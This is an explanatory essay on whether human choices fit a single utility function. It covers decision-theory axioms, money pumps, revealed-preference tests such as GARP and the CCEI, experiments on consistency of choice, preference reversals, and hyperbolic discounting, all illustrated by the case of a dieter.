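# Can a person be modelled as a single utility maximiser? Inner conflict, self-change and intelligence

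## What would it mean for a person to maximise one utility function?

Economists and decision theorists commonly describe a person as a single agent with one consistent set of preferences. They usually represent these preferences with a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. In this description, a person "maximises utility" by choosing the available option with the highest number. Many psychologists, and some philosophers and economists, doubt that this description fits a mind whose desires conflict and change. Some of them have proposed models in which a person consists of several parts with their own goals.

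Most nights at ten, a dieter throws a packet of biscuits in the bin, and the next afternoon she buys another on her way home. An economist who wants to model her with one utility function could explain this in several ways. Perhaps she wants only three biscuits a day, but shops sell them only in packets of twenty, so she bins the rest to control her portions. Perhaps she values biscuits more after a bad day at work, and she has had one. Perhaps one of the two acts was a mistake. If none of these explanations fits, then she ranks the same things one way at night and the other way in the afternoon, and no single ranking covers both. It would help to know whether she would buy a packet of three if the shop stocked one, and whether, at ten at night, she would pay the shopkeeper to refuse to serve her the next day. If she would pay the shopkeeper, the portion-control explanation would be harder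 to believe.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. Economists often work with revealed preferences, which they infer from what someone chose and what else she could have chosen. Most philosophers use "preference" to mean a judgement that explains the choice.

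The two main conditions for a person to maximise one utility function are that their preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good. They are transitive when whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If preferring an option just means choosing it, preferences are automatically complete, because a person who faces two options always ends up doing something. Completeness is far less obvious if preference is a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, which someone may have no settled way to compare.

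For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Because such preferences have no gaps or loops, one can rank the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a rank, and use the ranks as utilities. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 900.

Measuring how much more someone likes one thing than another also requires lotteries, an approach that Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. Suppose the dieter would most like a week without biscuits, next a week with biscuits on Saturday only, and least a week with biscuits every night. She can have the Saturday week for certain, or a lottery between the other two. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of the biscuit-free week, the Saturday week lies three quarters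 of the way up her scale. If the worst week is set at 0 and the best at 1, the Saturday week gets 0.75. If they are set at 1 and 5, it gets 4. The starting point and unit are arbitrary, but changing them leaves the relative distances between the options the same.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked which preferences over lotteries permit this kind of measurement. The preferences must satisfy completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, and two more axioms.

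Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in someone's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Many people say that they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10, which would violate continuity. Yet the same people accept a small chance of death when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B or C is at least as good as one that gives A or C at the same odds, whatever C is. Anything two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them.

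The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

where the lottery gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ. The proof builds *u* in the way the dieter's 0.75 came about. Give the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. By continuity, each outcome in between matches some lottery over those two; let its utility be the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence then allows one to replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery. What remains is a single chance of getting the best outcome, and that chance equals the expected utility.

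The theorem derives numbers from a person's preferences. It proves that a representation of those preferences exists, but it doesn't describe a mental process or require her to calculate anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make a similar point about a related theorem of Leonard Savage's, which derives a person's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. According to the *Notes*, the derived functions need not match her actual beliefs and desires, and a different formula might fit her psychology better, though inference to the best explanation still favours taking the functions at face value. That may be right for someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but it offers little help with someone whose preferences violate them.

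Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais introduced a problem in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets (the figures here are the encyclopedia's).

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

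Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also L3 to L4. The last column is the same within each pair, so independence requires ignoring it, and without it the two choices are identical. Preferring L2 to L1 implies that 0.34·u($2400) is greater than 0.33·u($2500) + 0.01·u($0). Preferring L3 to L4 implies the reverse, so no assignment of utilities fits both preferences.

### What is wrong with going in circles

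The best-known argument for satisfying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the chooser but together leave the chooser with a sure loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an example from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955). An academic can have a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title costs him only a little pay. But he prefers C to A, because the gap in pay is large. His preferences are understandable, since he cares about both title and pay, and which one decides his choice depends on the pair he is comparing.

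Suppose he starts with contract A and 10 in cash, and a dean charges him 1 for each swap. Suppose also that he would pay more than 1 to swap any contract for one he prefers.

| Trade | Contract held | Money left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A | 10 |
| Pays 1 to swap A for C | C | 9 |
| Pays 1 to swap C for B | B | 8 |
| Pays 1 to swap B for A | A | 7 |

He has the contract he began with and 3 less, and the dean can start again.

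Gustafsson accepts the obvious reply to this version, that the academic should have foreseen this. Suppose the academic knows the three offers in advance and reasons backwards. If he held B, he would take the last swap, so accepting the second swap would leave him with A and 7. He prefers to refuse it and keep C and 9. He therefore pays once to get C and stops. Nobody has exploited him, because he bought something he wanted more than what he had.

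Foresight does not protect the academic if the dean rearranges the offers. The dean now makes three offers in a fixed order, stopping when the academic accepts one. The first is to pay 1 and keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. If he refuses all three, he keeps A for nothing. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. At the middle offer he would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and he would take B. So at the first offer he is choosing between A less 1 and B. He prefers A to B by more than 1, so he pays. Looking ahead has led him to pay for something he could have kept for free. He could avoid this by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to it, but he would then have to turn down C at the last offer despite preferring it to A. Gustafsson argues that this kind of resoluteness does not solve the problem,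 though readers who have kept a promise to themselves may doubt this.

The dieter also seems to be trading in a circle, since she pays for a packet every afternoon and has none by bedtime. But the argument assumes that preferences stay fixed throughout the trades, and hers may have changed between ten at night and four in the afternoon. She could have a consistent ranking at each hour and lose money because she switches from one ranking to the other. A proof that cyclic preferences are irrational doesn't apply to that switch.

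### Three claims under one name

"People are utility maximisers" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

The most modest reading is that a person's choices are consistent enough for one utility function to represent them. This is an as-if model, meaning that it predicts choices whether or not the person computes utilities. Only choices count as evidence for or against it. The Allais pattern counts against it, as would a stable cycle in the person's choices, and economists have formal tests of revealed preference for larger sets of purchases.

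A bolder claim is that the brain chooses by computing a value for each option on a common scale, comparing the values, and acting on the highest. For each risky option, it would have to assign a utility to every possible outcome, multiply each utility by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Choices alone cannot establish that the brain does this. A woman who chooses what to eat from a printed ranking of dishes may choose consistently while her brain compares no values. A brain might also compute a single value for each option and still produce inconsistent choices, because the values change with hunger or tiredness. Other relevant evidence includes brain recordings, response times, and the order in which people look up information.

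Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes a related split: philosophers typically treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists typically treat them only as representations of preference. Okasha thinks the psychological reading is better for describing people, but that the economists' reading is indispensable for saying how people ought to choose. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* takes the economists' side even where the aim is to explain choices in everyday psychological terms. It argues that treating preferences as mental causes brings in controversial commitments, which fail to capture much unreflective decision-making and many choices that people make for good reasons. The dieter reaching for the usual shelf would be an example of unreflective choice. If that argument is right, it weakens the mechanism claim but not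 the consistency claim.

The remaining claim is that a person would settle into one consistent set of preferences if she noticed her inconsistencies and had full information and enough time to reflect. Testing this would require showing people their inconsistencies and seeing whether they revise their choices, whether the revisions last, and whether different routes of reflection lead the same person to the same preferences. The Allais case gives some reason to doubt the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people regard independence as a requirement of rationality but still want to say that there is nothing irrational about the choices that violate it.

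Decision theorists often ask for less than a complete ranking. Following Richard Jeffrey, most suggest that rational preferences must be coherently extendible, meaning that if a person has left some pairs unranked, it should be possible to rank them without breaking the other rules. But there may be many ways to do this. Avoiding money pumps doesn't require one particular ranking either. The academic can get out of his cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences, which leaves him with A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. The threat of exploitation gives him no reason to pick one of these over another. So even if reflection reliably removed inconsistency, it would not follow that each person already has one utility function to discover.

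### When every behaviour maximises something

We can always defend the consistency claim by choosing a utility function to fit the person's behaviour, but this makes the claim empty. If the options are whole histories of the world, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which the dieter does exactly what she in fact does, and 0 to all the others. She then maximises utility without fail, but so does a stone by the same method. Letting the function change from moment to moment has the same effect. At ten at night she gets more utility from the bin, at four in the afternoon she gets more from the shop, and whatever she does next will count as what she wanted most.

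A subtler version redescribes the outcomes, and it can fit a utility function to the Allais choices, which none could represent under the original descriptions. Suppose that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2400 is a different and worse outcome than simply getting nothing. Let the first have a utility of −1, the second 0, $2400 0.95 and $2500 1. Then L1 has an expected utility of 0.947 against 0.95 for L2, and L3 has 0.33 against 0.323 for L4. The academic can redescribe his options in the same way, by saying that he prefers B to A-when-I-could-have-had-it-free. Gustafsson concedes that without some restriction on how finely one may divide outcomes, the ban on cycles is compatible with any sequence of choices.

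This is a serious problem because the redescription is sometimes correct. People do feel worse about losing something they could have had. A model of someone's preferences ought to include everything that matters to her, and nobody can say in advance how much that is.

One response is Gustafsson's proposal to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This helps for judging people's choices, but it makes the test depend on a prior view of what people may reasonably care about. For describing people, another restriction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions seems more useful. It settles the content of someone's preferences by trading off fit against simplicity across all her attitudes taken together. A distinction between options then counts only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. If the dieter buys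 biscuits mainly after bad days, "biscuits after a bad day" is a real option for her, because it predicts next month's purchases. "Biscuits on the fourteenth" is not, if the date is all that sets today's purchase apart, because it doesn't help predict what she buys.

To make the claim testable, researchers must specify three things before they look at the results: how to describe the options, how long the utility function must stay the same, and which choices will be used to estimate it and which to check it. The length of time matters most for inner conflict, because the share of people with a single ranking falls from nearly everyone over one minute to hardly anyone over forty years. A claim about the dieter needs to cover at least a day to include what made her case puzzling.

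Some theorists instead use expected utility theory to organise a description of what a person believes and wants, not as a test the person can pass or fail. This use is coherent, but it means that the claim that people are utility maximisers cannot count as a discovery.

### Parts, and changes to them

The usual alternative to the single agent is a mind made of subagents, which are parts of the mind described as having their own goals and perhaps their own beliefs. A subagent with its own beliefs is very different from one that has only goals.

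In the weak sense, a subagent is a bundle of desires that tend to come and go together. "Part of her wants the biscuits" then means that biscuits would satisfy some of her desires and frustrate others. A person can feel torn in this way and still choose consistently, as a single utility function requires. Decision analysts routinely start from several rankings, one for each thing a person values, such as health, pleasure or money, and combine them into an overall ranking that satisfies the axioms under certain assumptions.

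In the strong sense, a subagent is a part that believes and plans. Sotala (2019) calls the model of a person as one agent with beliefs and goals a "leaky abstraction" in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, published on the online forum LessWrong. In computing, a leaky abstraction is a simplification that works until the details it hides affect the result. In the *Sequence introduction*, Sotala outlines a replacement in which subagents assign probabilities to a new behaviour being better or worse, and a subagent with enough weight can block a change that the rest of the system favours. On this account, akrasia (weakness of will, or acting against one's own judgement of what is best) is a disagreement among subagents about what to do.

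Sotala draws on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation, but the result is more a sketch of how a mind might work than a tested theory. Still, the strong sense has consequences that the weak sense lacks. A dieter who merely has conflicting desires will waver, but if some part of her plans, she might buy two packets and leave one in the car because that part expects the evening purge. A single planner whose preferences change with the hour could also hide a packet, though, so this behaviour alone would not show that part of her plans separately.

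The dieter may also try to change what she wants, for example by weaning herself off sugar until biscuits taste too sweet. Walking home by another road, by contrast, changes only which options she meets. Changing the desire itself is partial self-modification, in which a mind deliberately changes some of its own habits, desires or values but cannot rewrite all of them. The motive is often a higher-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern takes a person's preferences as given, so it can represent the dieter's preferences before and after the change, with a different function each time. A single function covering both periods would have to rank being someone who wants biscuits, as well as the biscuits themselves.

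## Do people's choices fit a single utility function when tested?

Economists can check whether one utility function represents a person's choices without knowing what she wants or how she decides. They vary the prices she faces and look for contradictions in what she buys.

Suppose the dieter has $8 to spend at a café on Monday and another $8 on Tuesday. On Monday an apple costs $1 and a biscuit $2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped. On a graph of apples against biscuits, the baskets that cost exactly $8 on a given day lie on a straight line, called a budget line, and her two budget lines cross. She buys 2 apples and 3 biscuits on Monday, and 3 apples and 2 biscuits on Tuesday.

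| | Monday's basket (2 apples, 3 biscuits) | Tuesday's basket (3 apples, 2 biscuits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost at Monday's prices | $8 | $7 |
| Cost at Tuesday's prices | $7 | $8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket for $7 and spent the spare dollar on another apple. She bought Monday's basket instead, so if she prefers more food to less, she prefers Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket for $7, so by the same reasoning she prefers Tuesday's. No utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

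### Afriat's theorem

A person directly reveals that basket x is at least as good as basket y if she buys x when y costs no more. She reveals it indirectly if a chain of these comparisons links x to y, as when she has directly revealed that x is at least as good as z, and z at least as good as y. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that whenever she has revealed in either way that x is at least as good as y, x cost at least as much as y on the day she bought y. The café purchases break this rule because Monday's basket cost only $7 on the day she paid $8 for Tuesday's.

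Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with the amount of each good will satisfy GARP. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous and increasing utility function fits all of them. The proof looks for two numbers for each purchase t, a utility level Uₜ and a positive number λₜ for what an extra dollar was worth to her that day. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

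Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ · (cost of basket s at day t's prices − cost of basket t at day t's prices)

In words, a basket that she could have bought for less on day t must have lower utility than the one she bought. At the café, Tuesday's utility would have to be below Monday's by at least λ for Monday, and Monday's below Tuesday's by at least λ for Tuesday, which is impossible. When GARP holds, the numbers exist and can be extended to baskets she never bought. The utility of any basket is the lowest value, across all days t, that the right-hand side takes when that basket replaces basket s. An economist can therefore build a utility function from her receipts, whether or not she used anything like it when choosing.

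Few people satisfy GARP over a long series of choices, so researchers also measure how far they fall short, usually with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). They multiply every budget by the same number e, between 0 and 1, and keep only the comparisons in which the rejected basket would still have fitted the smaller budget. The CCEI is the highest e at which no violation remains. The dieter's violation lasts until her $8 budget shrinks to $7, so her CCEI is 7/8, or 0.875. Loosely speaking, she is as inconsistent as someone who wastes an eighth of her money.

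*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. This happens when a contradiction depends on a rejected basket that cost exactly as much as the one the person bought. Even the smallest cut in the budget then removes that comparison and, with it, the contradiction.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes another measure, the money pump index, which is the amount a trader could extract from someone who violates GARP. A trader who bought each of the dieter's baskets on the day it cost $7 and sold it to her on the day she would pay $8 would make $2 for every $16 she spent.

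### How consistent are people?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget between two accounts by clicking on a point on a budget line. The slope of the line, which set the price of points in one account relative to the other, varied from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and one account at random, and participants received €0.25 for each point they had put in that account in that round.

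The average CCEI was 0.881, almost the same as the dieter's score at the café. Scores varied widely. On average, participants on low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those on high incomes, and older participants scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones. *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) reports an earlier laboratory experiment with students and staff at Berkeley. Their average was 0.954, even though 50 rounds gave them more chances to contradict themselves. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* (Li, Casalino and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap when people divided money between themselves and a stranger over 50 rounds. American physicians averaged 0.96, and a broad sample of American adults averaged 0.86.

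Choices can be consistent and still be bad. Someone who puts every point into the same account in every round gets a perfect CCEI, because she acts as if she cared only about that account. But she often buys the more expensive points, even though the cheaper ones are equally likely to pay out.

A subtler mistake has the same cause. Suppose a participant can afford 40 points in the blue account or 80 in the red one, or any mixture at that rate, and she chooses 30 blue and 20 red. For the same budget she could have had 20 blue and 40 red, which would give her an even chance of 20 or 40 points instead of 20 or 30. That option is better whatever her attitude to risk.

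To detect mistakes like these, the researchers added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and calculated the index again. The average fell to 0.733. The higher figure is the relevant one for whether some utility function fits, because even a strange function counts. The lower figure is a better guide to whether the function describes anything the participants were trying to achieve. Neither figure is a test of expected utility theory. Choi and colleagues point out that choices can satisfy GARP without satisfying that theory's axioms, and that the choices of people who are especially averse to disappointment can do so. The results are therefore compatible with the Allais pattern being common.

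Households also had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjustment for income, education, occupation and family structure. Further controls for past income, risk tolerance, conscientiousness and expected lifespan hardly changed the relationship. The main analysis covered only 517 households and the estimates are imprecise, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The correlation also doesn't establish that consistency makes people richer. But this relationship would be surprising if the scores reflected only careless clicking. The researchers interpret the scores as a measure of decision-making ability, which seems right to me only in a limited sense, because the scores' correlation with a short test of cognitive reflection was just 0.19.

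A score of 0.88 is hard to interpret without knowing what random clicking would score. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) gave 33 people 108 rounds of a very similar task and simulated 25,000 choosers who picked points at random. The median CCEI score was about 0.96 for the participants and about 0.48 for the random choosers. Random choosers would do better over 25 rounds, which offer fewer chances of a contradiction, so 0.48 is too low a benchmark for the Dutch sample. The comparison does show that participants in the longer task were much closer to perfect consistency than to chance. None of the 33 satisfied GARP exactly, so no single utility function exactly represented any participant's choices, though one was a good approximation for most of them.

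### A worm that passes

*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the food choices of a worm with 302 neurons satisfy GARP. The researchers clamped each worm at the boundary between two streams of bacteria, one a better food than the other, so that its head swung from stream to stream. The worm swallows some food each time its throat contracts, and the researchers counted the contractions with electrodes. They set the "price" of a food by changing its density, since a worm needs more contractions to get the same meal from a thinner stream.

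The researchers found no violations across seven budget lines. But each worm faced only one budget line, for 12 minutes, and the researchers applied the test to averages over groups of 6 to 28 worms. No individual worm could make inconsistent choices across budget lines, so the experiment cannot show that any of them has consistent preferences.

The seven lines were also a weak test, because simulated random choices passed it 87 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used curves fitted to their data to predict how the worms would choose on a set of 11 lines, which random choices pass only 6 percent of the time. The predicted choices passed with a probability of at least 98 percent. However, these predictions came from the same group averages, and the researchers did not test any worms on the 11 lines.

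Katzen and colleagues also prove that choices between two foods satisfy GARP whenever the share of effort spent on a food never falls as that food becomes relatively cheaper. This makes the test easier to pass than it looks, because a large group of worms that split their time at random would average about half its effort on each food at every price, and so would pass. But the real worms shifted towards whichever food became cheaper, and they ate mostly the worse food when the better one was very thin. Those shifts are the evidence that worms weigh quality against price, and they are visible without GARP.

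The result counts against treating consistency as a sign of intelligence, at least in a choice between two goods. A simple rule that responds smoothly to price is enough to produce consistent choices, and people can use such rules too. Choi and colleagues observe that someone facing a complicated problem may choose consistently because she has adopted a simple rule. If so, her choices may not reveal her real preferences.

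Consistent choices are not good evidence of a unified mind either. Katzen and colleagues propose a circuit in which some sensory neurons cut the worm's head swings short and others extend them, and the balance determines how long the head stays in each stream. They recorded from only one type of sensory neuron. It responded to changes in food quality, but its activity did not track the food's utility or value. If the proposal is right, many small opposing influences produce choices that look like those of a single maximiser. Something similar could be true of a person with conflicting desires.

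### When one function becomes two

Porter and Adams (2015), in *For Love or Reward?*, asked 190 adults in Oxford to divide tokens between themselves and someone else. Each participant faced 11 budgets with a parent as the recipient and the same 11 with an anonymous stranger. About 91 percent satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) when the recipient was a parent, and 89 percent when it was a stranger. But when the researchers pooled the two sets of choices and treated "money for the other person" as a single good, 73 percent violated GARP.

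These people cared about who received the money, and a utility function that counts money for a parent and money for a stranger as different goods could fit most of their choices, so there is little reason to call them irrational. Splitting the data does make GARP easier to satisfy, because it leaves fewer choices to compare, but Porter and Adams found that this did not account for the difference.

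The finer description is legitimate here, unlike one that treats every choice as a separate good. The researchers built the distinction into the experiment before seeing any choices, and each category still contained 11 choices that could have violated GARP. The distinction would also help predict what the same people give next time.

Evidence from moral judgements is less clear. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war when bombing more civilians would save more soldiers. Each person judged 21 versions in which the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. They also judged the same 21 with either civilians who had supported the war or soldiers who had volunteered. Within each story, between 71 and 78 percent of participants never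 violated GARP, whereas simulated random answers almost always did. Between stories, 78 percent of participants changed some of their judgements, usually by putting less weight on the lives of those who had taken part willingly.

A single function could fit these judgements if it treated willing and unwilling victims as different goods, as with parents and strangers. Guzmán and colleagues suggest instead that the mind builds a temporary ranking for each situation and discards it afterwards. Both accounts predict consistency within each story and changes between stories, so GARP cannot distinguish them. They differ on new situations, for which a person with one standing function already has a ranking, while a person who builds rankings as needed may have none until asked to choose.

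### Preferences that depend on the question

Some inconsistencies are much harder to explain by what people care about. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared two ways of finding out which of two bets someone prefers. One bet offers a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large one. For example:

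| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe bet | 35/36 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot, yet put a higher price on the long shot when they value each bet separately. Suppose someone who chose the safe bet prices it at $4 and the long shot at $5. If her prices are accurate, she values the long shot the same as $5, prefers $5 to $4, and values $4 the same as the safe bet. But she chose the safe bet over the long shot, so her preferences go in a circle.

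The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from flaws in the psychologists' experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they tested explanations such as a lack of real incentives and confusion about the task. The reversals persisted, even when participants played for real money. Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern well either, because it should produce errors in both directions, and people much less often choose the long shot and then price the safe bet higher.

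The cyclic argument holds only if choosing and pricing reveal the same preference, and they may not. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who set a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the chance of losing. If so, a person could have transitive preferences whenever she chooses, but different preferences when she sets a price.

A single utility function could still fit these answers if "the long shot when I am pricing it" counted as a separate good. This would even predict new answers, which was one reason to separate parents from strangers. But people giving money to a parent care that it is their parent, while hardly anyone wants a bet more because of how an experimenter asked about it. A redescription can predict well and still fail to describe what a person wants. To model her as one agent with one set of aims, it should also draw a distinction that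 she would care about if someone pointed it out.

### Do people have cyclic preferences?

In the best-known experiment on intransitive choice, participants chose between bets rather than pricing them. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported it in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five bets, with prizes falling from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents and the chance of winning rising from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring bets looked almost equally likely to win. Some participants tended to take the larger prize when they compared neighbouring bets, but the better chance when they compared the two extremes. Like the academic who weighs titles against pay, they based their choice on different considerations for different pairs.

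Tversky selected eight of 18 people for the main experiment because a preliminary session suggested that they might choose this way. The experiment can therefore show that such people exist, but it provides little evidence of how common they are.

Deciding what counts as a cycle is also difficult, because people often answer differently when they face the same pair of bets again. Tversky presented each pair many times and looked at which bet each participant chose more often. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober object that these majorities can form a cycle even if the person's preferences are transitive every time she chooses.

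Suppose the dieter ranks apples (A), biscuits (B) and crisps (C) differently on different days, and each of these rankings holds on a third of days:

| Ranking on the day | Prefers A to B? | Prefers B to C? | Prefers C to A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |

Over many days, a person could choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her most frequent choices would then form a cycle, even if her preferences were never cyclic on any single day.

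A fairer test asks whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed frequencies. On every day when she prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer A to C. It follows that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The dieter's frequencies give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. If she had made each of the three choices 80 percent of the time, the total would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce those frequencies. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies with models of this kind, and concluded that many seemingly intransitive results were compatible with transitive preferences.

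This weakens the case that people have stable cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show that a single utility function fits their choices. The dieter in the example has three rankings and moves between them. Defending her transitivity this way means giving up the claim that one ranking represents her choices over time. The mixture model also allows any ranking on any day, so choices can fit it even if it isn't the right explanation.

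### Noise, or more than one ranking?

A simpler explanation of changeable choices is that a person has one utility function and the brain computes it imprecisely. Kurtz-David and colleagues looked for evidence of this in their brain-scanning experiment. They estimated how much each choice added to a participant's overall inconsistency by leaving it out and recalculating the score, and compared these estimates with brain activity during the choice. Parts of the medial prefrontal and cingulate cortex were more active during more inconsistent choices. Several of these areas were also more active when the participant chose something of higher estimated value. The primary visual cortex, which served as a control, showed no such relationship.

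The researchers propose that random variation in how the brain computes value causes many inconsistent choices. Their results fit this proposal but do not establish it. One of the areas where scans link activity to inconsistency, the anterior cingulate cortex, is also associated with difficult choices and with monitoring one's own behaviour. Higher activity there might be a response to a hard choice rather than the cause of the inconsistency.

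Noise and changing rankings should in principle produce different patterns of choice. If noise causes a person's inconsistent choices, they should occur mainly when two options are close in value, and knowing her situation should not help predict which way she will err. If her ranking changes, her choices should shift together in a predictable direction. The experiment with parents and strangers, the moral dilemmas and the preference reversals all show this kind of shift. The small violations that remain within each set of choices look more like noise.

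A person's preferences can also appear to change when only her circumstances have changed. A household may want to eat better in a festive month, even though food costs more then. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), which applies GARP to panel data, describes a model in which the household sets a target level of utility for each period and reaches it as cheaply as possible. The target can rise for the festival without changing how the household ranks baskets of food, so its purchases can still satisfy GARP.

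When choices are all of one kind, people often behave much as if they were maximising a single utility function, and that function may remain a useful model for years. Li and colleagues report that estimates of people's altruism from one experiment strongly predicted estimates from the same experiment three years later. The model does worse when researchers combine choices that people see as different in kind, and worse still when people's answers depend on how the question is asked. A richer utility function may solve the first problem, but adding detail to account for the second only records the inconsistency.

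The standard experiments are also poorly suited to the dieter's problem, because they present dozens of similar choices in quick succession, leaving little time for hunger, tiredness or temptation to change. She might score 0.96 both at ten at night and at four the next afternoon, with a different utility function fitting each set of answers. A researcher would have to pool the two sessions to find the conflict, and then decide whether "a biscuit at four" and "a biscuit at ten" are different goods or the same good ranked differently. Calling them different goods would not remove the conflict if, at night, she would pay to stop herself from buying biscuits the next day.

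## Why do people act against their own earlier plans?

If the dieter would pay tonight to stop herself buying biscuits tomorrow, she must expect to make a choice tomorrow that she objects to now. This could happen in at least two ways. Her preferences may have changed by the time she reaches the shop, and if they changed only because the biscuits are nearer, not because of news or a new need, this is time inconsistency. Or she may show weakness of will, buying the biscuits even though she thinks, as she picks up the packet, that she would do better to leave it.

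Time inconsistency and weakness of will can each occur without the other. Someone who sincerely changes her mind every afternoon is not weak-willed in this sense, and someone who gives in to temptation may have held the same judgement all day. Economists mostly study time inconsistency, because they can ask a person on Monday what she wants for Friday and again on Friday. Weakness of will is harder to observe, since only the person herself can report what she thought best when she acted. Philosophers also disagree about how it is possible.

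### How a nearer reward overtakes a larger one

People usually discount later rewards, meaning that they count them for less than the same rewards now. The standard assumption in economics is exponential discounting, in which each day of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value:

V = A · δᴰ

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay in days, and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the dieter can have a reward of 50 on day 10 or a reward of 100 on day 13. If δ is 0.9, the three extra days multiply the value of the larger reward by 0.9³, or 0.729, so it is worth 1.46 times as much as the smaller one. That ratio is the same on every day up to day 10, so she never switches to the smaller reward. If δ is 0.7, she prefers the smaller reward on every one of those days, which shows that an exponential discounter can be extremely impatient and still have consistent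 preferences over time.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that people discount hyperbolically instead. In the usual formula,

V = A/(1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k at 1 per day, the two rewards have these values:

| Day on which she compares them | 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
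| 9 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

The person prefers the larger reward until the smaller one is two days away, when they value the two equally, and after that they prefer the smaller one. Waiting three more days for the larger reward raises the divisor only from 11 to 14 when judged on day 0, but from 1 to 4 when judged on day 10.

The new preference may not last. A review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a drinker who plans in the morning to work in the evening, then frustrates the plan by drinking in the afternoon. His problem is getting through the hours in which he prefers the drink.

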